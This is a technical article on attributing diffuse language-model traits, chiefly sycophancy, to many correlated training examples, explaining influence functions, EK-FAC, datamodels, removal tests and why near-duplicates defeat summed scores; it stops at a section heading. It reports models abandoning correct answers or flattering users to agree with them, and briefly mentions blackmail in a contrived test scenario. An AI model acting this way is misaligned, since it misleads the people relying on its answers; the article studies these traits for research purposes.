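# Attributing diffuse model traits such as sycophancy to many correlated training examples

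## Background: traits, training stages and the question attribution asks

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if its developers had removed, added or reweighted particular training examples. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks each estimate into a behaviour to explain, a training entity to credit with it, and a measure of influence linking the two. Most studies credit individual examples, and the behaviour is often as narrow as the loss on one test item.

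A trait is a tendency that a model shows across many prompts. A sycophantic assistant, for example, agrees too readily with its user in conversations about both drug doses and long division. This habit may come from thousands of training examples that closely resemble one another.

### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step. Developers turn such a network into an assistant in several stages, each with its own data. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example because Ai2 released the data for every stage and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each one.

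Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material. At each position, training raises the probability of the token that actually came next by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. This produces a base model, which continues text competently but does not consistently answer questions. Mid-training then uses 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code. Ai2 deliberately included instruction-following examples and written-out reasoning in this mix, so an Olmo model has already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before the stages meant to turn it into an assistant. A short further stage trains the model on long documents.

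Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on prompts paired with responses to imitate. The loss is the same as before, except that it typically covers only the assistant's side of the conversation. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists this setting for a small model of the previous Olmo generation.

Preference training uses preference pairs: a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict which response people prefer, and the assistant then trains to score well with it. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without the reward model. DPO gives each response $y$ an implicit reward

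$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the response's probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the checkpoint that training started from, and $\beta$ a constant. Training widens the margin between the chosen response's reward and the rejected one's. The signal lies in the difference between two responses, so an attribution method has to score the pair and not the chosen response alone.

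In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own responses to problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful responses more likely.

A trait can enter at any of these points, and a later stage can partly undo the effect of an earlier one. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B Instruct increased during SFT and decreased during DPO.

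### Sycophancy and how researchers measure it

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, and it covers several behaviours. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in separating sycophantic praise, which is flattery, from sycophantic agreement, in which the model gives up a correct answer or endorses a false claim to agree with the user. The studies they review give this separation some support, having found that agreement and flattery correspond to independent directions in a model's internal activations. An attribution result for one therefore need not carry over to the other.

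To attribute a trait, researchers first have to measure it. Blank and colleagues do this with two-turn conversations in which the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a standard test of factual knowledge, and the user then objects. They wrote 11 objections of varying force, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." They tested each objection on the same 1,000 questions, chosen so that every model in the study answers all of them correctly at first. This keeps differences in knowledge out of the comparison. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of these 11,000 conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer. The rate still depends on how the objection is worded. When the objection named a specific wrong answer, every model switched more often, although the ranking of the models mostly stayed the same.

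When a trait can't be measured by checking responses against a right answer, a judge has to score them. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, wrote 100 questions and a scoring rubric for each of their traits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, and had another language model grade the responses. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* uses the same method for "date confusion", a Gemini model's tendency to doubt that the year is 2026. The score is the percentage of responses to 800 prompts in which an automatic grader finds such doubt.

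How often a model changes its answer to match a user's suggestion is an imperfect measure of sycophancy, because it also depends on how strongly the model favored its original answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. The gap is the log-probability lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and the push is how much the suggestion shrinks that lead. The answer flips to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the original gap, so a push of two units can overturn a gap of one but not a gap of five. Post-training (everything from SFT onward) multiplied the gaps by roughly two to twenty in the models tested. A post-trained model can therefore flip less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

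This helps explain why researchers disagree about which stage produces sycophancy. The common explanation is that preference training produces it, because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three open model families with three benchmarks: factual rebuttals, stated opinions, and social advice in which the model can spare the user's self-image. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In contrast, Blank and colleagues measured an increase in Olmo 3 7B's sycophancy from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

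On the rebuttal benchmark of Yang and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% between those stages. The benchmark uses open-ended questions in mathematics and medicine, and its rebuttals escalate until the strongest cite a source. A test that harsh may be less sensitive to what preference training adds.

Yao and colleagues offer a partial reconciliation, based on 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every base model deferred to claims placed in the prompt, and already gave a professor's word more weight than that of a stranger known to be unreliable. Capitulation after an objection was largely absent from the base models they could test but present in every post-trained checkpoint. On this evidence, a search confined to preference data could find some causes of capitulation but would miss the causes of much of the deference.

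### The counterfactual question and its price

The question in attribution is what the trait score would have been if a given set of training examples had been absent. The direct way to answer it is to delete those examples and train again. The computing time this takes depends on the training stage. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing time used for each stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model.

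| Stage | GPU-hours, final run |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 234,475 |
| Mid-training | 4,848 |
| Long-document training | 4,781 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 2,409 |
| SFT on instructions | 167 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 225 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,777 |

A university group could repeat the DPO stage once, but not once for each of its roughly 260,000 preference pairs. Leaving each pair out in turn would take some 58 million GPU-hours, about seven times what Ai2 used for training and experiments on the whole Olmo 3 family. For pretraining data, even a single such test is expensive, because every later stage would have to run again on the altered base model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training a 32-billion-parameter model from start to finish takes about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at market rates.

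Retraining is noisy as well as expensive. Two training runs on identical data differ because of random initialisation and the order of the examples, and these differences will usually hide the effect of one example among hundreds of thousands. Researchers therefore estimate the effect of single examples without retraining, and retrain only to check the effects of large groups.

### The influence function

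The usual estimate is the influence function, a tool from robust statistics. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled it up to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. The derivation takes a few lines. Training on $N$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$ looks for the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss

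$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Now give one example $z_m$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_m, \theta)$. The optimum shifts to a new point $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$. At any optimum the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to the parameters, is zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

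Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, shows how fast the optimum moves:

$$H \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. What matters in the end is some measurement $f$ of the model, such as the log-probability of a sycophantic reply to a test prompt. By the chain rule, the influence of $z_m$ on $f$ is

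$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

The training gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the example moves the parameters, and the query gradient $\nabla f$ gives the directions that affect the measurement. The inverse curvature matrix between them rescales the movement. Giving the example slightly more weight moves the parameters far in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, but only a little where it curves sharply, because moving further would raise the loss on the other examples.

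The formula can be checked by hand on a model with one parameter, $\theta$, fitted to 1,000 numbers with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The optimum is the mean of the numbers, say 10. The curvature is 1, so for a new number, 110, the formula gives an influence of 100 on the mean and a predicted shift of 100/1,000 = 0.1. The true shift is 100/1,001. The approximation is excellent for one example among many, but it is a linear extrapolation, and the derivation does not guarantee that it holds when a quarter of the data is removed.

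An influence score is the change in the measured quantity per unit of weight, and each example in a dataset of $N$ examples has weight $1/N$. In the same case, with 260,000 examples and a log-probability as the measurement, a score of 520 predicts that adding one more copy of the example would raise the log-probability by 0.002. Removing the example means $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change has the same size but the opposite sign. The measurement must also have a gradient. A flip rate is a count, so researchers replace it with a smooth quantity such as a log-probability.

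### What EK-FAC approximates

For a model with seven billion parameters, $H$ would have seven billion rows and as many columns, too many for any computer to store or invert. The derivation also doesn't strictly apply, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and a large network has no unique minimum. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace $H$ with a related, better-behaved matrix, the Gauss–Newton Hessian, and add a small constant along its diagonal (damping) so that an inverse always exists. The score then approximates a slightly different counterfactual, namely how the finished model would move if further training changed its loss on one example while penalising any departure from its present outputs and parameters. They checked their scores against that quantity, but left open how well it matches the results of real retraining.

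Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) is an approximation that makes the inverse practical to compute. It treats the network's layers as independent, which breaks the matrix into one block per layer. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its block still has 16 million rows. EK-FAC approximates the block using two matrices of only 4,000 rows each, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the loss gradients at its outputs vary together. These two matrices determine a set of axes, and the eigenvalue correction measures the curvature along each axis from sampled gradients. Inverting the result amounts to dividing by those values.

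The program saves further computation by multiplying the query gradient by the inverse matrix once, after which each training example needs only one gradient and one dot product. Rosser and Lee scored about 25,000 fine-tuning examples in roughly two hours on eight GPUs, but EK-FAC was still the most computationally demanding attribution method they tried. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC only to pretrained models, and only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold part of a language model's parameters.

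Researchers often add up the influence scores of individual training examples. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a project that summed these estimates over training documents to see which kinds of text contributed to a model's social reasoning. This relies on the assumption that group influence, the effect of removing a whole set of examples together, equals the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The two can differ, and the assumption is weakest when a dataset contains many near-copies of the same example.

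### Datamodels

A different approach accepts the cost of retraining and uses it efficiently. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train a model on a random subset of the data, record the measurement of interest, and repeat with fresh subsets many times over. Each run yields a list of zeros and ones, marking which examples were present, and one output. A linear regression then predicts the output from the list:

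$$f(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_j \theta_j \mathbf{1}[z_j \in S].$$

In this formula, the $\theta$s are regression weights, no longer network parameters. The weight $\theta_j$ estimates how much including example $j$ changes the output, averaged over the random sets of other examples it appeared with. The method uses no gradients or curvature matrices, so the measured output can be anything a researcher can compute, including a flip rate.

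Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. Their datamodels, regressions fitted to these runs, predicted the average outputs of new training runs with a correlation above 0.99. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, but 300,000 runs of the Olmo 3 DPO stage would take over 67 million GPU-hours. Language model researchers therefore use datamodels more as an ideal than as a practical method.

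Two features of the method matter for broad traits. A datamodel averages over training runs, so it describes the training procedure rather than any one finished model. Ilyas and colleagues also fit the regression with the lasso, a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, because they expected that a given prediction would not depend on every training example. That is reasonable for a prediction about one photograph of a frog, but it may well be false for a trait that depends slightly on every example.

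### The filter-and-retrain test

A filter-and-retrain test can check attribution scores from any method. Researchers rank the training examples by score, remove the highest-scoring ones, retrain from the same starting checkpoint, and measure the trait. Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of their fine-tuning set and, in a second round, the top 25%. They compared the outcome with a model trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

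Comparing targeted removal with random removal changes the conclusions. Removing any data shortens training and weakens its effects, and random removal also takes out a proportional share of the responsible examples. Rosser and Lee's testbed, where they knew the cause in advance, shows how large this effect can be. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model misbehave well beyond finance, with 6,000 harmless conversations. The trained model gave misaligned responses 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest cut the rate by about a third, to 12.2%. But removing 6,000 examples at random cut it to 13.9%, so the ranking accounted for less than two percentage points of the drop.

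A difference of that size could also be chance. If a trait appears in 30% of responses, measured on 100 prompts, the standard error is between four and five percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) accounts for that variation by repeating every filtering experiment 12 times, with four initialisations and three orderings of the data. Few studies of larger models can repeat their experiments that many times.

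If removing the top-ranked examples changes the behaviour clearly more than removing random ones, that is good evidence that the removed examples mattered. A failure is harder to interpret, because the scores may be poor or there may be no small set of examples responsible. A testbed with a known cause helps to rule out poor scores. Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that attribution methods normally simulate removing a little data. That suits a behaviour that depends on a few examples, but if any large enough part of the dataset produces the behaviour, removing a few examples will have no effect, however good the ranking.

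## What it means for a trait to be concentrated or diffuse

Most work on attribution assumes that a behaviour has few causes in the training data. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) describe the "data attribution hypothesis", the belief that a specific set of training examples explains a specific behaviour. They point out that this hypothesis tacitly requires the set to be small compared with the whole corpus. Their method does not require this, and relates a model's performance on a question to how much similar text the training data contains.

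Some methods need the assumption that few examples have an effect. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates how each of up to 1,000 overlapping subsets of the data affects a prediction, then uses those estimates to calculate the effects of single examples. Its largest experiment had about 11.4 million examples, so the equations have infinitely many solutions. The paper's theorem guarantees the right one only if nearly all the effects are zero. The number of subsets the theorem requires grows in proportion to $k\ln(n/k)$, where $k$ of the $n$ examples have an effect. In that experiment, this expression is about 617 if 50 examples have an effect and about 70,000 if 10,000 do.

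Dagli and colleagues report that most of the influence on a single prediction comes from a small fraction of the training examples. This may not hold for traits, because a trait score averages over many prompts, and different examples may influence the response to each one.

The word "diffuse" can also mislead, because it can refer to how many situations a trait shows up in, whereas attribution depends on how widely the trait's causes are spread through the training data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers taught a model undesirable traits by altering a small subset of its post-training data. Filtering out individual tokens worked less reliably for "broad, diffuse traits". Those traits showed up in many situations, but by design they came from a small part of the data.

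### Necessity and sufficiency

Let $T(S)$ be the trait score after a training stage that uses only the examples in $S$, averaged over training runs. $D$ is the full dataset and $\varnothing$ the empty one, so $T(\varnothing)$ is the score of the checkpoint before the stage and $T(D) - T(\varnothing)$ is the size of the trait. Researchers can test any set of examples in two ways:

$$\text{loss}(S) = T(D) - T(D \setminus S), \qquad \text{gain}(S) = T(S) - T(\varnothing).$$

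The loss is how much the trait score drops when researchers remove $S$, and the gain is how much of the trait $S$ produces on its own. $S$ is necessary if the loss equals the whole trait, and sufficient if the gain does.

If every example has a fixed effect and the effects add up, loss and gain both equal the sum of the effects in $S$. A gap between them means the examples interact. For example, suppose a dataset contains two copies of the only document that teaches some fact. Removing one copy causes no loss, but training on one copy without the other still teaches the fact.

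The result of a removal test also depends on what, if anything, replaces the removed examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained a Gemini base model on 10,000 prompts, using responses from another Gemini model for some prompts and responses from Olmo 3's training data for the rest. On 734 of the prompts, one of the two responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini responses on only those prompts was enough to produce date confusion, and using Olmo responses on only those prompts was enough to prevent it. The set was therefore both sufficient and necessary when responses were swapped, but dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. A replacement response teaches the model to do something else in the same situation, whereas after a deletion the model generalises from the remaining examples, including milder forms of the behaviour.

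*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates "untraining" a set of examples, which should give the model that would have resulted without them, from "unlearning" the behaviour they show, which should also remove what the model learned from other instances. In practice nobody can list every instance, so deleting all the obvious flattery from a dataset doesn't show what the model would be like with no flattery in its data.

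### Four kinds of trait

A trait is *concentrated* if it largely disappears when researchers remove a small, identifiable part of the training data. It is *diffuse* if no small part accounts for it. Diffuse traits come in three kinds. A trait is *additive* if very many examples each contribute a little to it, so that it shrinks in proportion to the amount of data removed. It is *redundant* if many different subsets of the data are each enough to produce it. It is *elicited* if it was already latent in the model before the training stage and almost any data from that stage brings it out.

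An invented example shows how to tell them apart. Suppose that fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raises a model's rate of sycophantic agreement from 10% to 30%. These 20 points could arise in several ways:

- **Case A, concentrated:** 100 examples contribute 0.15 points each, and the other 9,900 contribute 5 points between them.
- **Case B, additive:** every example contributes 0.002 points.
- **Case C, redundant:** any 2,000 examples produce all 20 points, and smaller sets produce proportionally less.

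| Trait | Points lost by removing the top 1% | Points lost by removing a random half | Points gained by training on the top 1% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, concentrated | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| B, additive | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| C, redundant | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In case A, a random half of the data contains about 50 of the 100 strong examples, which contribute 7.5 points, and half of the weak ones, which contribute 2.5. In case B, it contains 5,000 examples that contribute 0.002 points each. In case C, the remaining 5,000 examples are still more than enough to produce the trait.

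Removing the top 1% of examples distinguishes the concentrated trait, which falls by 15 points, from the additive one, which falls by 0.2. It doesn't distinguish additive from redundant, because no practical evaluation could detect a loss of 0.2 points. Removing a random half distinguishes additive from redundant but not concentrated from additive, so a researcher needs both tests. Both also need enough test prompts, since a fall from 30% to 20% is only about one and a half standard errors with 100 prompts, compared with about five with 1,000. Removing a random half also shortens training. Researchers can offset this by going through the remaining half twice, although repetition may have effects of its own.

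Google DeepMind's team ran something close to the random-half test by randomly mixing Gemini and Olmo responses in varying proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses. Blackmail in a contrived scenario seemed to emerge with fewer Gemini examples, as a redundant trait would, though those results were noisier. The smooth rise in date confusion could come from either a concentrated trait or an additive one, because a random mixture contains a proportional share of any strong examples.

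### Telling elicited traits from redundant ones

An elicited trait, like the redundant trait in case C, survives the removal of either the top 1% of examples or a random half. The model learns a redundant trait from many fine-tuning examples, whereas it could already produce an elicited one before fine-tuning, perhaps because it had read a lot of text by obliging assistants. Fine-tuning only made it act like such an assistant.

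One way to tell an elicited trait from a redundant one is to train the same checkpoint on unrelated data, such as programming problems with plain solutions. Only an elicited trait should still appear. Google DeepMind's team applied this logic by training the Gemini base model entirely on Olmo's prompts and responses, and neither date confusion nor blackmail persisted. If they had, that would have suggested that pretraining had already established them. That result would have been harder to interpret, though, because data that look unrelated can still contain traces of a trait. For example, a coding answer that goes along with a user's mistaken premise trains the model slightly toward agreeing.

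Researchers can also test the earlier checkpoint directly. They can give it the opening words of an assistant's reply and see whether its continuation shows the trait, or compare the probabilities it assigns to sycophantic and neutral replies. They can also look for a trait direction, a vector in the model's internal activations that separates responses showing the trait from responses that don't. Finding the trait is stronger evidence than failing to find it, since a base model that has the trait may not show it if it can't follow the format of a conversation. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt, which suggests that at least part of sycophancy develops before fine-tuning.

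A trait can be partly latent before fine-tuning and partly learned during it. For example, fine-tuning might bring out 15 points of latent sycophancy and teach another 5. Even perfect filtering of the fine-tuning data would then remove only the 5 points that were taught.

### The share of influence held by the top examples

Researchers often measure concentration from influence scores alone. Grosse and colleagues calculate the share of all positive influence that belongs to the highest-scoring $k$ percent of examples:

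$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top } k\%} I_i}{\sum_{i:\, I_i > 0} I_i}.$$

If the scores are accurate, the top 1% of examples account for 75% of the influence in the concentrated case and 1% in the additive case. In the redundant case, removing any single example changes nothing, so every score is zero and the share is undefined. Estimation error would still produce a ranking in practice, but that ranking would be noise.

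The top-ranked examples can therefore look meaningful when they aren't. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces the confidence expressed in language models' outputs back to their training data. For one 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the top-ranked post-training example was unrelated to the question and scored only 0.029. The top examples for two other OLMo models were relevant and scored above 0.2. The paper concludes that looking only at the most influential examples can be misleading, and recommends also using statistics over many examples.

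Negative influence also distorts the share. Suppose that, of the 9,900 weak examples in case A, 5,200 add 0.01 points each and 4,700 subtract 0.01 each. Together they still contribute 5 points, and removing the top 100 examples still removes 15 of the 20 points. But the positive scores now add up to 67 points, so the share of the top 1% falls from 75% to 22%. Grosse and colleagues suspected that their own shares understated concentration for this reason, and they knew of no good correction.

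Changing the denominator doesn't solve the problem. Dagli and colleagues use absolute scores, which would give a share of 13% here. Dividing by the net total of 20 points gives the right answer in this case, but the result becomes meaningless when positive and negative influence nearly balance. If the net total were 5 points, the top 1% would account for 300% of it.

### The exponent of the tail

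A power law describes how quickly very high scores become rare. Above some cutoff $x_{\min}$, the density of scores is proportional to $x^{-a}$, and a smaller exponent $a$ means a heavier tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the share $W$ of the total that the top fraction $P$ holds, for $a > 2$:

$$W = P^{(a-2)/(a-1)}.$$

With $a = 2.1$, the top 1% hold 66% of the total. With $a = 3.1$, they hold 9%.

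So it matters which exponent a paper reports. The fraction of scores above $x$ also follows a power law, but with the exponent $a - 1$. Grosse and colleagues write their formula for this cumulative curve, but their rule for when the variance becomes infinite is correct for the exponent of the density. A reader who mistakes one exponent for the other will be off by a factor of seven when the reported value is 2.1.

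The exponent is also fitted to only a small part of the data. Grosse and colleagues used the top 500 of about 5 million sequences, and Newman's formula gives shares only of the total above the cutoff. Two traits can therefore have the same exponent even if the sequences above the cutoff account for 90% of the total for one trait and 1% for the other. Researchers have to choose the cutoff, which Newman warns takes judgement.

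### The smallest removal that changes the trait

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask directly what removing data could do. They wanted to know whether the conclusions of economics papers depend on a handful of observations. Their Maximum Influence Perturbation, $\Psi_\alpha$, is the largest change that anyone could cause by dropping at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Applied to a fall in a trait score over $N$ examples, it is

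$$\Psi_\alpha = \max_{|S| \le \alpha N} \left[\, T(D) - T(D \setminus S) \,\right].$$

The Perturbation-Inducing Proportion turns this round. It is the smallest fraction whose removal causes a change larger than a chosen amount $\Delta$:

$$\alpha^*_\Delta = \inf\{\alpha : \Psi_\alpha > \Delta\}.$$

Broderick and colleagues report "NA" if no removal is enough. For a change of 10 points, half of the trait in the example, the proportion of examples that must be removed is 0.7% in the concentrated case, 50% in the additive case and 90% in the redundant case. This proportion is the measure closest to the definition of a concentrated trait, and it doesn't assume that effects add up.

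Nobody can search a large dataset exhaustively for the smallest set of observations whose removal changes a conclusion. Testing every set of 4 observations out of 400 would take more than a billion analyses, or 33 years at one second each. Broderick and colleagues instead rank the observations by influence score, select from the top until the scores add up to the change they are looking for, and repeat the analysis once without the selected observations. If the conclusion changes, this proves that a small decisive set exists. If it doesn't, removing a different set might still change it.

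An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows how much the ranking matters. For each of 300 test images, they looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make a classifier get it wrong. Using datamodels, they estimated that for a fifth of the test images, removing 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough. With the best rival ranking, the estimate was over 600. When they retrained without the sets they had found with datamodels, over 90% of the predictions flipped. The rival ranking therefore made these predictions look at least 15 times as diffuse as they were. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) applies the same idea to text classifiers and treats the size of the set as a measure of how robust a prediction is.

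Better scores for single examples don't fully solve this. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that even in linear regression, ranking observations by their exact individual effects can miss the most influential set. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) found in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that removing one observation at a time and recalculating all the effects after each removal passed every test they tried. Doing this for a language model would require retraining after every removal.

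### Fragile traits

A result can have a small Perturbation-Inducing Proportion even when it has many causes. Broderick and colleagues re-analysed a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on household profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping one household changed the estimate to +0.4, and dropping 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars. It would be odd to say that those 15 households had caused the original result. Broderick and colleagues show that this sensitivity can arise without any outliers and with a correct model, whenever the net effect is small compared with the opposing effects of individual observations.

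The same could happen with a trait. Suppose that 5,100 of the 10,000 examples each add 0.1 points of sycophancy and the other 4,900 each subtract 0.1. The total is again 20 points. Removing any 200 of the 5,100 eliminates the trait, so 2% of the data appears to be responsible for all of it. Yet those 200 examples are no different from the remaining 4,900 that add sycophancy, and the top 1% of examples account for only 2% of the positive influence.

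Broderick and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratio is low in such cases. The signal is the change of interest, and the noise is $N$ times the root mean square of the individual effects. When examples pull in opposite directions by 0.1 points each, the noise is 1,000 and the ratio is 0.02. In case B, where every example adds 0.002 points, the noise is 20 and the ratio is 1. A trait with a very low ratio is fragile, and a list of the examples whose removal would eliminate it explains little about where it came from.

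### The smallest amount of data that produces the trait

The corresponding measure of sufficiency is the smallest fraction of the data that produces a given amount of the trait on its own. Producing 10 points takes 0.7% of the data in the concentrated case and 50% in the additive case, the same fractions as for removal. In the redundant case it takes 10%, compared with 90% for removal, and this gap identifies redundancy.

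The number of examples needed to produce an effect depends on whether researchers look for the best possible subset or take a random one. In case A, 67 well-chosen examples produce 10 points, but a random subset would have to contain half the dataset to do the same. Google DeepMind's team also mentions that a model overfits to very small training sets, so its behaviour may be weak evidence of what the same examples do as part of a larger dataset.

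Even a clean result shows only that the data can produce the trait. A few hundred flattering replies might be enough to make a model sycophantic, but that wouldn't show they caused an existing model's sycophancy if thousands of other examples would have had the same effect.

Examples can also be redundant within a small part of the data. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 examples are paraphrases of one another, only they teach the trait, and any 50 of them are enough to teach it. The trait is concentrated, because removing these 300 examples eliminates it. But each has an individual effect of zero, because removing it leaves 299 others that teach the trait. Removing the top-ranked 1% wouldn't eliminate the trait either, since at least 200 of the paraphrases would remain.

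## Near-duplicate and correlated examples: why single-example scores mislead

The 300 paraphrases in the previous example form a near-duplicate family, a group of training examples that are copies or paraphrases of one another or that share a template or source. Such a family can produce a whole trait while every example in it scores close to zero. Adding up the scores doesn't fix this, and in a simple model we can calculate exactly how far off the sum is.

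### What "correlated" means for training examples

People use "correlated" for several relationships between training examples. Two examples may have similar gradients, so training on either one moves the parameters in nearly the same direction. They may share a template or a source, such as a news agency or a crowdworker. Or they may always appear together, because developers add or drop whole datasets at a time.

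Training examples can be related because they have similar gradients, come from the same source, or are included in training together. These relationships often coincide, but they don't have to. A reply that flatters a poet and one that flatters an accountant may have similar gradients but come from different sources. One crowdworker's examples may pull a model in opposite directions. Two exact copies have identical gradients, but a researcher can still train on one without the other.

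When two examples always appear together, no analysis of the existing training runs can separate their effects. A regression can estimate the total but could divide it between them in any way. Researchers can avoid this by training on random subsets, as Ilyas and colleagues do for datamodels. When two examples have similar gradients, the effect of one depends on whether the other is present, and training on random subsets doesn't change that. A shared source needn't cause either problem, but developers can see it in their records, so it often decides which examples they remove as a group.

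### The simplest case: k copies of one example

Suppose that a single parameter $\theta$ measures how readily a model agrees with its users. The training data contain $k$ copies of one sycophantic example, each pulling $\theta$ towards 1 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. A regulariser of strength $r$ pulls it back towards 0 with the penalty $\frac{r}{2}\theta^2$. (Having $r$ plain examples with a target of 0 would come to the same thing.) At the minimum the two pulls balance:

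$$k(\theta - 1) + r\theta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{k}{k+r}.$$

With $k = 100$ and $r = 10$, the fitted value is 0.909. Without any of the copies it would be 0, so the family as a whole contributes 0.909.

To find the first-order effect of one copy, treat the total weight of the copies as a continuous quantity $w$, so that $\theta = w/(w+r)$, and take the slope at $w = k$:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dw} = \frac{r}{(k+r)^2} = \frac{10}{110^2} \approx 0.00083.$$

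The sum over 100 copies is 0.083. The ratio of the true effect to this sum is

$$\frac{k/(k+r)}{kr/(k+r)^2} = \frac{k+r}{r},$$

which is 11 here. The error builds up late, as the table shows for removals of different sizes.

| Copies removed | Predicted fall in θ | Actual fall in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.076 |
| 90 | 0.074 | 0.409 |
| 99 | 0.082 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.909 |

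The influence function predicts the effect of removing a single copy almost perfectly, but it underestimates the effect of removing all 100 because it uses the curvature of the loss with every copy present. The gradients of the 100 copies add up to about 9.09. The influence function divides this sum by that curvature, 110, and gets 0.083. Once the copies are gone, the curvature is only 10, and dividing by that gives the right answer, 0.909.

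Summed scores can also put families in the wrong order. For a family of $k$ copies the sum is $kr/(k+r)^2$, which rises until $k = r$ and then falls. With $r = 10$, the sum is 0.083 for a single example, 0.25 for ten copies and 0.083 again for 100. The true effects are 0.091, 0.5 and 0.909. Ranking by summed influence would therefore tie the family of 100 with an example that appears once.

Datamodels do better, but by less than one might hope from a method that uses real retraining. A random half of the data contains about 50 of the 100 copies, and the slope there is about 0.0028 per copy. A regression fitted to such halves would give the family a total of roughly 0.28. Random halves almost never leave out all 100 copies, so the regression has no data on that removal, which is the one that matters most.

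The severity of the problem depends on $k/r$. If $r$ were 10,000, the same 100 copies would have an understatement factor of 1.01, and adding up their scores would be fine. A family is hard to attribute when it dominates whatever opposes it, which in a real language model includes all the other training data and the decision to stop training early. Nobody can read off a value of $r$ for such a model.

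### Masking, amplification and cancellation

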